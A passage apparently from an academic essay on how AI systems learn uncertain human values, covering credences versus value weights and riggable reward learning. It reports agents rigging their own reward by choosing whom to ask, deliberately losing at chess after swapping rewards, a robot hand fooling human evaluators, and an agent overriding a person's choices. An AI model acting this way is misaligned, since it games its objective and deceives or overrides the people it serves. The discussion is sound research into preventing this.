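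Incomplete preferences are easier to defend. Suppose the assistant requires unanimity and starts with a plan for clinics and a garden, worth 11 on U1 and 1 on U2. Somebody offers to swap this for parks, worth 0 and 10. Neither plan is better on both functions, so the assistant may accept. It may then accept a swap from parks to clinics without the garden, worth 10 and 0, for the same reason. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up 1 worse off on each function than when it started.

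Unlike in the cyclic case, the assistant does not have to make either trade. It can follow the rule of never accepting an option that is worse on every function than one it has already turned down. After giving up the clinics with a garden for the parks, it would therefore keep the parks and refuse the plain clinics. The drawback is that its choices now depend on its history. An assistant that had started with the parks could accept the same offer of plain clinics.

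A subtler loss comes from judging decisions one at a time. Suppose one project would gain 10 on U1 and lose 1 on U2, and another would lose 1 on U1 and gain 10 on U2. If the assistant does nothing whenever the functions disagree, it rejects both projects, though together they would have gained 9 on each function. It can avoid this loss by applying unanimity to whole policies instead of single choices. But if it can also randomise, its policy will be among the best for some weighted sum of U1 and U2, as the moral parliament's bargains were. It then behaves just like an agent that gives each function a weight, even if nobody chose the weights.

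## Whether probabilities can be told apart from value weights

An expected-value calculation multiplies each credence by a value weight, and only the product affects which option ranks first. An assistant that gives U2 little influence may think that U2 is probably wrong, or that it is probably right but little is at stake under it. Riedener argues that a theory of uncertain values has to explain this difference, because an everyday grasp of probability isn't enough to explain it. The difference is hard to define because the assistant could make exactly the same choices in either case.

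Decision theorists met this problem when they tried to measure beliefs by bets. For the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a person has credence 0.25 in rain if she regards 25 pence for certain as a fair swap for a bet that pays a pound only if it rains. The swap measures her credence only if a pound is worth as much to her when it rains as when it doesn't. Later theorems derive probabilities and utilities together from a person's preferences, and the best known, published by Leonard Savage in 1954, seems to yield exactly one probability distribution. But Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that this uniqueness depends on assuming that a payoff has the same utility in every state of the world, which no choice the person makes can confirm.

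### Changing the probabilities without changing a choice

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed how much freedom is left once the assumption goes. Let p_i be an agent's probability for state i, and let U_i(a) be the utility of what option a produces in that state. Take any other probabilities q_i, as long as none of them is zero. Multiplying and dividing each term by q_i gives

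Σ p_i · U_i(a) = Σ q_i · [(p_i / q_i) · U_i(a)]

The left side is the expected utility of option a for an agent with probabilities p and utilities U. The right side is the expected utility of a for a second agent with probabilities q, whose utilities in each state i are the first agent's multiplied by p_i/q_i. The two sides are equal for every option, so both agents rank all options the same way. For example, if the two states in a problem each have probability 1/2, changing the probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3 leaves every expected utility the same if the utilities in the first state are multiplied by 3/4 and those in the second by 3/2.

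The agent's choices show which states have nonzero probability, because multiplying a probability of zero by any value weight still gives zero. They don't constrain the probabilities any further.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated this with dollars and yen. In a version with two states, a dollar will buy either 100 yen tomorrow (a strong yen) or 200 yen (a weak yen). A trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if the yen is strong and one that pays a dollar if it is weak. An observer in New York assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in either case, and infers that she thinks the two equally likely. An observer in Tokyo sees the same tickets as paying 100 yen if the yen is strong and 200 yen if it is weak. He assumes that a yen is worth the same to her in either case, and infers that she gives a strong yen a probability of 2/3 and a weak yen 1/3.

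Both observers will always predict the trader's choices correctly. The New York observer calculates that a ticket paying a dollars if the yen is strong and b dollars if it is weak is worth 0.5a + 0.5b dollars to her. The Tokyo observer calculates that it is worth (2/3) × 100a + (1/3) × 200b yen, which is always 133⅓ times the New York figure. Savage's axioms give no reason to prefer either observer's account, because the trader's preferences satisfy them in both currencies. To find out what she believes about the exchange rate, someone would have to know which currency, if either, is worth the same to her whether the yen is strong or weak.

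Probabilities are harder to separate from value weights when the uncertainty is about values. With a bet on a horse race, it is at least natural to assume that lunch will be equally good whichever horse wins. When the states are "U1 is right" and "U2 is right", there is no such default, because the two functions disagree about how much an outcome such as a clinic is worth. Methods such as equalising variance supply a common scale, but the credences inferred for the AI then depend on the choice of scale.

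### Two assistants that always agree

Compare two versions of the planning assistant, named after their credences:

| | Credences in U1 and U2 | Value weights | Combined weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 assistant | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 20/80 assistant | 0.2 and 0.8 | 3 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

The 20/80 assistant assigns U2 four times the probability of U1, but gives a unit of value under U1 six times the weight of a unit under U2. Both assistants score clinics at 6, parks at 4 and the even split at 7, so both split the money evenly.

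De Finetti's bets don't distinguish the two assistants. Suppose a million dollars for the city is worth one unit under each function, and somebody offers to pay a million if U1 turns out to be right. Both assistants value this bet at $600,000. The 60/40 assistant gives U1 a 60 per cent chance of being right. The 20/80 assistant gives it only a 20 per cent chance, but the money would be worth three times as much to it in that case.

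One might expect evidence to drive the two apart, since they start from such different beliefs. Bayes' rule prevents this. If P(e) is an assistant's overall probability for the evidence e, its combined weight for U_i after seeing e is

w_i · P(U_i) · P(e | U_i) / P(e)

Here w_i · P(U_i) is the old combined weight, which is the same for both assistants. The likelihood P(e | U_i) is also the same, because they have the same model of how people with given values behave. Only P(e) differs, and it divides both of an assistant's combined weights by the same number, so it can't affect the ranking.

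Suppose again that a resident, offered only clinics or parks, picks clinics. As before, the probability of this is about 0.88 if U1 is right and 0.12 if U2 is. The assistants then stand as follows:

| | Credences | Combined weights | Clinics | Parks | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 assistant | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.92 and 0.08 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 20/80 assistant | 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.95 and 0.18 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 14.9 |

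Their credences are still far apart, but the 20/80 assistant's scores are all about 2.12 times the 60/40 assistant's, so both now fund clinics. The same would happen after any number of further choices. The assistants also agree on when to seek evidence. Asking first is worth 9 to both, because the value of a plan that waits for an answer depends only on the combined weights and the likelihoods.

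What they disagree about is what the resident will do. Before the choice, the probability that she picks clinics is

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.58

for the 60/40 assistant, and

0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.27

for the 20/80 assistant. These are the two values of P(e), the number that dropped out of the comparison between options. One assistant expects her to pick clinics and the other expects her to pick parks, and yet they have the same plan for either event.

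The argument holds only if both assistants compute the likelihoods on each function's own scale, before they apply value weights. If the 20/80 assistant put 3·U1 into the noisy-choice formula, it would expect a resident who holds U1 to pick clinics more than 99 times in 100, and its updates would no longer match the other assistant's. Scaling U1 this way would be a mistake unless the value weights also carry information about how people behave, because β already accounts for how reliably a resident acts on U1.

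The split between credence and value weight also starts to matter if someone changes one of the two. Suppose a programmer resets all value weights to 1 before any evidence has come in. The 60/40 assistant behaves as before, but the 20/80 assistant now scores clinics at 2, parks at 8 and the even split at 7, so it funds parks. Similarly, a person who asks the assistant for its opinion and then makes her own decision wants its beliefs without its value weights, and she could not work out those beliefs from a record of its past decisions.

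### What learning does separate

Stuart Armstrong's short forum post *Probabilities, weights, sums* (2020) considers an agent that must maximise 0.5·R1 + 0.5·R2, where R1 and R2 are reward functions. The halves could be the probabilities that each function is right, or weights that express how important each one is. Armstrong says the two readings play the same role if the agent will learn nothing more about which function is right. In that situation, he also treats any two probability distributions over reward functions as equivalent if they have the same average reward function. For example, an agent with credence 1/4 in 2·R1 and 3/4 in (2/3)·R2 would behave like one with credence 1/2 in each of R1 and R2.

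The condition about learning is needed only if "weight" means a fixed coefficient, like those in the city council's formula. Learning distinguishes such a coefficient from a probability, because the assistant with that formula still splits the money after the resident picks clinics. Learning never distinguishes a probability from a value weight, which is attached to a function that may or may not be right. In the example above, 1/4 and 3/4 would still produce the same choices as 1/2 and 1/2, however much evidence the assistant received about which function is right.

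An observer who watches an AI learn can tell whether its combined weights contain a credence, because evidence changes a credence but not a settled coefficient. The observer cannot tell how much of a combined weight is credence.

### Riedener's hypothetical judgements

Riedener thinks probabilities can be told apart from value weights if one looks beyond choices. He defines an agent's credence in a theory as the weight the agent gives that theory when judging which options are better given its uncertainty. Simply asking people how confident they feel would, he says, produce rather arbitrary guesses. A person might also report no confidence in a theory that visibly affects her decisions.

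Riedener's method uses two sets of judgements. The first is about which option would be better if U1 and U2 had certain stated chances of being right. To avoid presupposing the notion he is defining, Riedener suggests imagining that God chose the true theory with a random device whose chances are known. Because the chances are given, any remaining difference in how much the theories count must come from value weights. The second set is about the agent's actual situation, with no probabilities stated, and the combined weights can be inferred from it. Dividing the combined weights by the value weights gives the credences.

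The two assistants would answer these questions differently. If the device had given each function a chance of one half, the 60/40 assistant would score clinics and parks at 5 each and the even split at 7, so it would split the money. The 20/80 assistant would score clinics at 0.5 × 3 × 10 = 15, parks at 2.5 and the split at 12.25, so it would fund clinics. From such answers one can work out that, with equal chances, the 20/80 assistant counts a unit under U1 six times as much as a unit under U2. In its actual situation the ratio is only 1.5 (0.6 to 0.4), so its credence in U1 must be a quarter (1.5 / 6) of its credence in U2, which gives 0.2 and 0.8.

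Riedener proves that the credences obtained this way are unique if both sets of judgements satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the hypothetical ones respect the Pareto condition, and the two sets fit together. When two prospects differ only in what happens if U1 is right, fitting together means that an agent that prefers one of them also prefers it in the hypothetical case. Without this last requirement, the actual judgements might reflect a scale of value unrelated to the hypothetical ones.

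He considers someone deciding whether to become a vegan. She is sure that only welfare matters but unsure whether an animal's welfare counts as much as a human's or half as much. Becoming a vegan would raise animal welfare by some amount and lower human welfare by 60 per cent of that amount. She judges that if the two theories were equally likely, a human death would be equally bad whichever was right, so human welfare has the same value on both. Given her actual uncertainty, she finds risking two human deaths if animals count fully just as bad as risking one if they count half, so her credences in the two theories must be 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. Becoming a vegan is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on the first theory and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on the second, for an average of 1/15 when weighted by her credences. She should therefore become a vegan, even though she thinks it is more likely to be the worse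 option.

Some critics doubt that numbers of this kind count as credences. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg object to similar definitions in ordinary decision theory because real people are too inconsistent to have such numbers. They add that anyone who does have them maximises expected utility automatically, so telling her to do so is useless. Riedener answers that the advice is to follow the axioms, which a person can violate. David Christensen points out that beliefs explain emotions, reactions and much else, as well as judgements about options. Riedener agrees, but replies that when evidence from these other sources conflicts with a person's considered judgements, the judgements ought to guide her.

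Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has credences but is indifferent among all things. Riedener replies that his definition gives a sufficient condition for having a credence, and that such monks are very rare. The example is less far-fetched for AI, since a weather-forecasting program assigns a probability to rain but has no preferences. We can learn that probability without consulting the program's judgements about options.

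A more practical worry is whether the hypothetical judgements mean anything. Brian Hedden says that he has few if any intuitions about which options are better under moral uncertainty. Riedener thinks that most people can make at least the simple comparisons. But isolating value weights requires more complex judgements about what would be best if a random device had decided whether equality matters, and many philosophers think that moral principles could not have been different.

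When the candidate value functions describe actual people, a developer can test some of these hypothetical cases. For example, the assistant could serve a resident drawn at random from a list on which exactly half hold U1 and half hold U2. If it trusts the draw, it should have credence 0.5 in each, whatever it believed about the city, so its decision would show its value weights. This works because the draw replaces the assistant's credences, whereas ordinary evidence multiplies them by shared likelihoods. The developer must still assume that a unit of value counts for as much in the experiment as in the city.

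### Doing without credences

Riedener describes a fallback in case his definition fails, called Weighted Value Maximisation, which drops credences. If an agent's judgements about its actual situation satisfy the axioms and a version of the Pareto condition, they amount to adding up a set of functions, one for each theory, whose relative sizes are fixed. The theory does not split a function's size into a credence and a value weight. The 60/40 and 20/80 assistants are then the same assistant described in two ways, with a combined weight of 0.6 on U1 and 0.4 on U2. Riedener says he knows of nobody who has defended this theory, and he prefers expected value maximisation if it can be made to work.

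For an AI, the fallback is more workable than this lack of supporters suggests. The assistant could store only its combined weights and multiply them by the likelihoods whenever evidence arrives. After the resident picks clinics, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.53 and 0.05, and clinics score 5.3 against 4.0 for the even split. The assistant could also work out whether to ask before acting, because that calculation also needs only the combined weights, but it could not calculate how likely the resident was to pick clinics.

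Riedener still wants credences because they connect choices to evidence. If someone counts human welfare for vastly more than animal welfare, a critic might want to say that she is too confident in a theory that favours humans, given the arguments against it. Combined weights alone don't allow this criticism, because a combined weight can be high without much confidence. He distinguishes the credences a person has from those her evidence warrants, and the idea of being warranted by evidence makes no sense for a combined weight.

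### Can choices ever reveal beliefs?

Some decision theorists have looked for special circumstances in which choices reveal probabilities. The economist Jacques Drèze argued from 1961 onwards that this happens when the agent can influence which state comes about. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people may take less care to prevent a loss once they are covered for it. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the example of a manager who bets on whether a colleague's employee will be promoted. By praising or criticizing the employee, she can give the promotion any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. She will raise it to 3/4 if her bet pays out on a promotion, and lower it to 1/4 if her bet pays out on no promotion.

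Her influence makes it much harder to swap one set of probabilities for another. Suppose an observer claims that when she bets on the promotion, she thinks its probability is 1/2. To keep her choices the same, the observer has to divide the probability of promotion by 1.5, multiply the probability of no promotion by 2, and adjust the utilities in the opposite direction. The same utilities must also explain her bets against the promotion. For those bets, the same factors change the probability of promotion from 1/4 to 1/6 and the probability of no promotion from 3/4 to 3/2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The only factors that work for both bets leave the probabilities unchanged.

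Baccelli proves more generally that only one assignment of probabilities fits an agent's choices if the agent can influence the states in enough ways to produce as many linearly independent probability distributions over the states as there are states. The proof assumes that all ways of exerting influence are equally burdensome to the agent and that the utility of a payoff in a given state does not depend on which bet the agent has taken.

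Some influence over every state is not enough to separate an agent's probabilities from its utilities, although Drèze and a co-author wrote that it was. In Baccelli's counterexample, an agent can change the probabilities of three states but always leaves the first and third equally likely. An observer can halve the probability assigned to the first state and double the utilities there, then raise the third state's probability by half and cut its utilities to two thirds. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the new description fits the same choices. Even when probabilities can be identified this way, they describe what the agent thinks would happen if it used its influence in various ways. They therefore combine its beliefs about the world with its beliefs about its own power, and Baccelli sees no general way to separate the two.

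The same mathematics applies to agents that don't maximise expected utility. An agent that holds a set of probability distributions, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option, also uses different probabilities for different options. Its set of distributions can therefore be identifiable even if the agent has no influence over anything. Baccelli cautions that the set may reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs. The problem remains for expected value maximisers without influence, including the planning assistants. Giving an assistant influence over which value function is right could reveal its beliefs, but this would be an odd remedy because the assistant could then change what people want.

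*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) enlarges the set of events by adding a proxy, an event in which the agent has no stake once it knows the original state. The agent's choices reveal its beliefs about the proxy given each state, and Tsakas uses those conditional beliefs to recover its beliefs about the states. The resident's pick resembles such a proxy, because once the assistant knows that U1 is right, it does not value her pick for its own sake. Both assistants give her picking clinics a probability of 0.88 if U1 is right and 0.12 if U2 is. Someone who also knew an assistant's overall forecast f that she picks clinics could calculate its credence in U1 as (f − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12), which is 0.6 for a forecast of 0.58 and 0.2 for a forecast of 0.27.

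*Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) identifies both people's beliefs and their state-dependent utilities from how often they make each choice when they have more or less information. Two levels of information are enough, or one if the observer knows how the information is generated. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes the method's use in studying discrimination. An employer who turns down applicants from some group may believe they would do the job badly, or may not want them around. Either reason can lead to the same rejections, just as credences and value weights lead to the same budget.

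Frequencies alone would not distinguish the two planning assistants, because they respond identically to every piece of evidence and so would fund clinics equally often in any series of cities. The frequencies are informative only if we also assume that an assistant's credences match how often each function is right. That assumption may be reasonable for an experienced employer, but it is what a developer would most like to check about a new AI system.

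### The Jeffrey-Bolker rotation

In Savage's and Riedener's frameworks, beliefs and values start out separate. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory that mixes them more thoroughly. An agent ranks events, including its own actions, by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. Each event E has a probability P(E) and an expected value V(E), and Q(E) is their product. When two mutually exclusive events are combined, their P values add and so do their Q values, while V is the ratio Q/P.

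One can therefore draw each event as an arrow on a graph, P units across and Q units up. Events whose arrows have greater slopes rank higher. Rotating all the arrows by the same small angle changes every P and Q but not the order of the slopes, as long as all the arrows still point to the right. The agent's preferences stay the same, but part of what was represented as value is now represented as probability.

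Tilting one axis is enough to show the effect. Suppose the 60/40 assistant has not yet decided between clinics and parks and gives each a probability of 1/2, independently of which function is right. Replace each P by P + 0.1·Q, keep Q as it is, and rescale so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

| Event | Old P | Old V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics, and U1 is right | 0.30 | 10 | 0.40 | 5 |
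| Clinics, and U2 is right | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Parks, and U1 is right | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Parks, and U2 is right | 0.20 | 10 | 0.27 | 5 |

Under the new description, the expected value of clinics falls from 6 to about 3.75 and that of parks from 4 to about 2.86, so clinics still come first. The good outcomes are more probable and less valuable than before. The probability that U1 is right is 0.75 given that the assistant funds clinics, and 0.43 given that it funds parks. The assistant now treats its own decision as evidence about what is valuable, as an optimist might. Unlike the swap between the 60/40 and 20/80 assistants, this change does not multiply each candidate value function by a constant.

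This freedom is limited because the new probabilities must stay positive, which rules out every such change if the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower bound. A designer can also require that the assistant's credence in U1 not depend on what it is about to do, and the new probabilities in the table violate that. The requirement is sensible for a system one is building, but it is an extra assumption about what the system believes, and the system's preferences among events would not show whether it holds.

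### Forecasts and internal states

Besides watching an AI's choices, a developer can ask it for forecasts, compare them with what happens, and look inside the system. Economists who accept only choices as evidence of belief cannot use these other methods.

A forecast can reveal an AI's credences only if the AI isn't choosing it to promote U1 or U2. Suppose the assistant loses value according to the square of its forecasting error, a standard way to reward honest probabilities, and that this loss is the same on each function's own scale. The 60/40 and 20/80 assistants will both report 0.58, although the 20/80 assistant believes 0.27. An error would matter six times as much to the 20/80 assistant if U1 is right, so it shifts its forecast towards that case. A forecast that reveals credences would need to come from a component trained only to predict, or from a system that reports its beliefs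 honestly whatever is at stake.

A developer can test whether such forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.58 happen about 58 per cent of the time. If residents of comparable cities pick clinics in 58 cases out of 100, the 20/80 assistant has the wrong beliefs, even though it made the same decisions as the 60/40 assistant in all of those cities. The test's reliability depends on the accuracy of the model of human choice. With β at 0.02, residents choose almost at random and the two forecasts would be about 0.51 and 0.47. Telling them apart would take far more data, and a small error in β could be mistaken for a large error in credence.

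A system is easiest to inspect when its designers have kept beliefs and values in separate parts. AssistanceZero, the assistant for the building game, uses a network to predict the person's goal, so a researcher can read its credence in a given goal directly. In a language model, the researcher would first have to find an internal quantity that functions as a credence. One test would be to change that quantity and observe both the model's forecasts and its choices. Raising the 20/80 assistant's credence in U1 from 0.2 to 0.6 should move its forecast from 0.27 to 0.58. If the researcher raised its value weight on U1 instead, the assistant might fund different things, but its forecast should stay at 0.27.

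All of this depends on the candidate value functions making different predictions about something. U1 and U2 do if they describe what residents want. But the government that is unsure how much future people count may have two theories that make the same predictions, which leaves it no forecasts to compare. An AI in its position could store a combined weight of 0.4 for one of the theories and never act differently from an AI that called the same number a credence. Riedener's hypothetical judgements are then the only way left to tell probabilities from value weights, and someone who finds those judgements empty has good reason to accept his fallback.

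## Whether an AI can bias what it learns about its values

An AI system that learns what people value can change the evidence it learns from. It may choose whom to ask, how to word the question and what people see before they answer. In many designs the answers also determine the score that the system will later maximise, so some answers would let it score higher than others.

The simplest failure occurs when an AI system treats its own choices as evidence about its values. Suppose the planning assistant, with its original credences of 0.6 in U1 and 0.4 in U2, can fund only clinics or parks and therefore funds clinics. It then updates on this choice as it would on a resident's, although the choice gives it no new information about the city. An agent that held U1 would have chosen clinics and one that held U2 would have chosen parks, so the assistant immediately becomes certain of U1. If it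 allows for noise, with β at 0.2, its credence in U1 rises to 0.92 after one such decision and 0.99 after two.

The mistake is in the likelihood. The assistant funded clinics because of its credences, and would have done so whichever function was right. The choice therefore has probability 1 under both functions, and Bayes' rule leaves the credences alone. A general condition, conservation of expected evidence, catches this kind of error. An agent's credence now must equal the average of the credences it might have after seeing the evidence, each weighted by its probability:

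P(U) = Σ_e P(e) · P(U | e)

When the assistant watches a resident choose between clinics and parks, it expects its credence in U1 to go to 0.92 with probability 0.58 and to 0.17 with probability 0.42, for an average of 0.6. An assistant that learns from its own choices starts at 0.6 but knows it will end at 1.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each, and the complete record is a history h. A learning process ρ is any rule that turns a complete history into a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The pitfalls arise because the rule need not be Bayesian.

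Let R̄(h) be the average reward function after history h, and let ξ be the agent's prior over environments, the ways in which the world might respond to its actions. The learning process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π, and stays so from every point partway through a history. This is conservation of expected evidence, applied to the average reward function. If some policy can shift the sum, the process is riggable, and the agent can push what it "learns" towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

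A stronger property is that the agent's actions have no effect on which function is right. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment μ settles the probabilities of the reward functions and the history matters only as evidence about μ:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

Otherwise it is influenceable. The assistance games described earlier are uninfluenceable, because chance fixes θ before the robot does anything.

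Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. In an example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for a white win and a black win without swapping the sides. Each function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. After a swap, though, the agent gets its reward when its opponent wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

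### Choosing which parent to ask

In the paper's main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. The banker reward function is easier to satisfy, giving a reward of 10 where the doctor function gives 1.

Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what the child already believes. If the child is sure the parents will agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

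If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent is equally likely to give either answer, but it is influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker function without knowing what the father would say, so that function must be right in this world. By the same reasoning from the father's answer, the doctor function must be right too. They cannot both be right, so the child is not discovering a fact about the world.

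Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a gridworld, a small grid of squares that an agent moves around. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south, while the father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The money pays 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope pays 1 under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. Until the agent has asked somebody, it maximises the average of the two functions. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was the correct one. They then trained a standard agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, and a corrected agent, which aims at whatever the mother would say. They repeated each training 1,000 times, with these results for the best policies:

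| Answers the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Corrected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

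In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but walks to her and back because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. It skips the father, who is closer, because his answer would leave it with at most 0.7. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking and keeps counting half the value of the money. In the third, it asks the father only because he is closer, and half the time his answer contradicts the mother's.

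The wasted steps in the first case are a mild form of a general problem. Suppose asking the mother also brings a penalty of 1 under both functions. In the simple version without a grid, the child still asks her, because that gets it 9 and asking the father would get it only 1. Yet asking the father is better by 1 on both the banker and doctor functions. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent that maximises expected reward with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward on every candidate function in this way. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent do so. A riggable process may therefore look harmless only because of the particular rewards involved.

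They also proved that every unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. This offers limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process may need reward functions that neither parent would recognise as advice. To match the child who finds all four combinations equally likely, it needs functions such as one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

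### The correction and its costs

The correction relies on a counterfactual. An agent might be told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the goal is the function somebody wrote there an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, tampering is useless, because a forged note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

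In general, the designer picks a default policy and defines the right reward function as the one the learning process would have arrived at under that policy. In the gridworld, the default was to walk straight to the mother. This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the mathematics gives no reason to choose the mother over the father, so the designer has to make that choice as a value judgement.

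The correction also limits what people can change later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The researchers hope for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to adjust. The correction can also make an AI disregard what people learn from it. Suppose a resident stops wanting a riverside park after the assistant shows her a flood map. An assistant that aims at what she would have said without its influence has to ignore her better-informed view.

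### When the model of human choice is wrong

An agent can satisfy conservation of expected evidence by its own calculations and still be misled, because the condition averages over what the agent expects to see. If it misunderstands how people choose, their actual choices can steadily shift its credences toward the wrong values.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a person's behaviour reveals little about their reward function without a model of how that person chooses actions. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Even an observer who knows π perfectly cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would turn it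 into π.

In the clinics example, a resident who holds U1 and has a β of 0.2 picks clinics over parks 88 per cent of the time. So does a resident who holds U2 and has a β of −0.2, meaning she tends to pick the option that is worse by her own values. If the assistant treats positive and negative β as equally likely whichever function is right, its credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however often it watches her choose between clinics and parks.

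A preference for simple explanations does not exclude the perverse resident. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. With a short addition, any such program can also produce the policy π by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short addition turns the policy into an absurd explanation, such as a person who wants nothing and follows π regardless, or one whose only reward is for doing exactly what she does. These explanations are about as short as any can be. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function also adds almost no length, so the explanation that she wants the opposite and is systematically wrong is about as simple as the true one.

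Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation needs more information, such as how much irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove this last step. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. Such assumptions make the problem tractable. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) holds that anyone who knows a person's behaviour and how rational or irrational that person is can deduce the person's preferences. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann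 take as a sign that people share such assumptions.

The noisy-choice formula with a positive β is one such assumption, and it rules out the perverse resident. Ordinary biases are harder to rule out. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. A user who notices only half the successes of an option that works 80 per cent of the time behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 40 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart, and in simulations every classifier the researchers tried scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

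Intervention can help detect confirmation bias, in which a user discounts failures of an option she already believes in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased one persists. In favourable simulated cases, 16 forced failures were enough to distinguish the two types with high reliability. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real users, and say researchers should never fabricate outcomes. The same test cannot identify a user who overlooks successes.

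People may also misjudge what the AI has done. In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it looked as if it were grasping the ball. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists the case as an exploitation of human perception.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. An evaluator who praises the hovering hand because she thinks it is holding the ball has shown that she values grasping. In their model, she weights each feature of an outcome, as she perceives it, by how much she likes that feature, and her score is the sum.

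Suppose a reviewer scores code on whether it works and whether it has security holes. She gives a working program 2 because she overlooks its hole. If she never notices a hole in any program, her scores carry no information about how much she dislikes them, and a reward function that favours holes fits her feedback perfectly. But if she notices a hole in a second working program and gives it −3, a system with a record of which holes she noticed can infer that working code adds 2 to her score and a noticed hole subtracts 5. It can then correct the first program's score to −3, even though she never noticed that hole.

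Lang and Forré prove that the inference succeeds if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features that the human evaluator perceives in the examples. She need not judge every example correctly, but she must sometimes recognise each kind of fault. The system must also know what she believes, so much of the difficulty shifts to working out her beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest approximating them with the internal states of a language model, perhaps one prompted to think like a human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal.

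A poor model of choice is more dangerous when the AI can change how people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can override a person's behaviour so that she pursues some new goal perfectly. Suppose the agent sees a 1 per cent chance that the new behaviour would express her true values. Leaving her alone is worth 50 on her present values. Overriding her is worth 49.7 on those values, but 100 if the new goal is the true one, which gives an expected value of about 50.2. The agent therefore overrides her, even though it is 99 per cent sure that this makes things worse. To prevent this, a designer would have to rule out in advance that the overridden behaviour could reveal her values.

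### When the right function is missing

Under Bayes' rule, a candidate value function that starts with a credence of zero stays there. One that nobody has thought of has no credence at all, not even zero. *Bayesian Variations* (Vallinder, 2018) illustrates this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a person who wakes up connected to an unconscious violinist who needs the use of their kidneys for nine months. Someone hearing the story for the first time has no prior credence about whether the person must stay connected, because the question had never come up.

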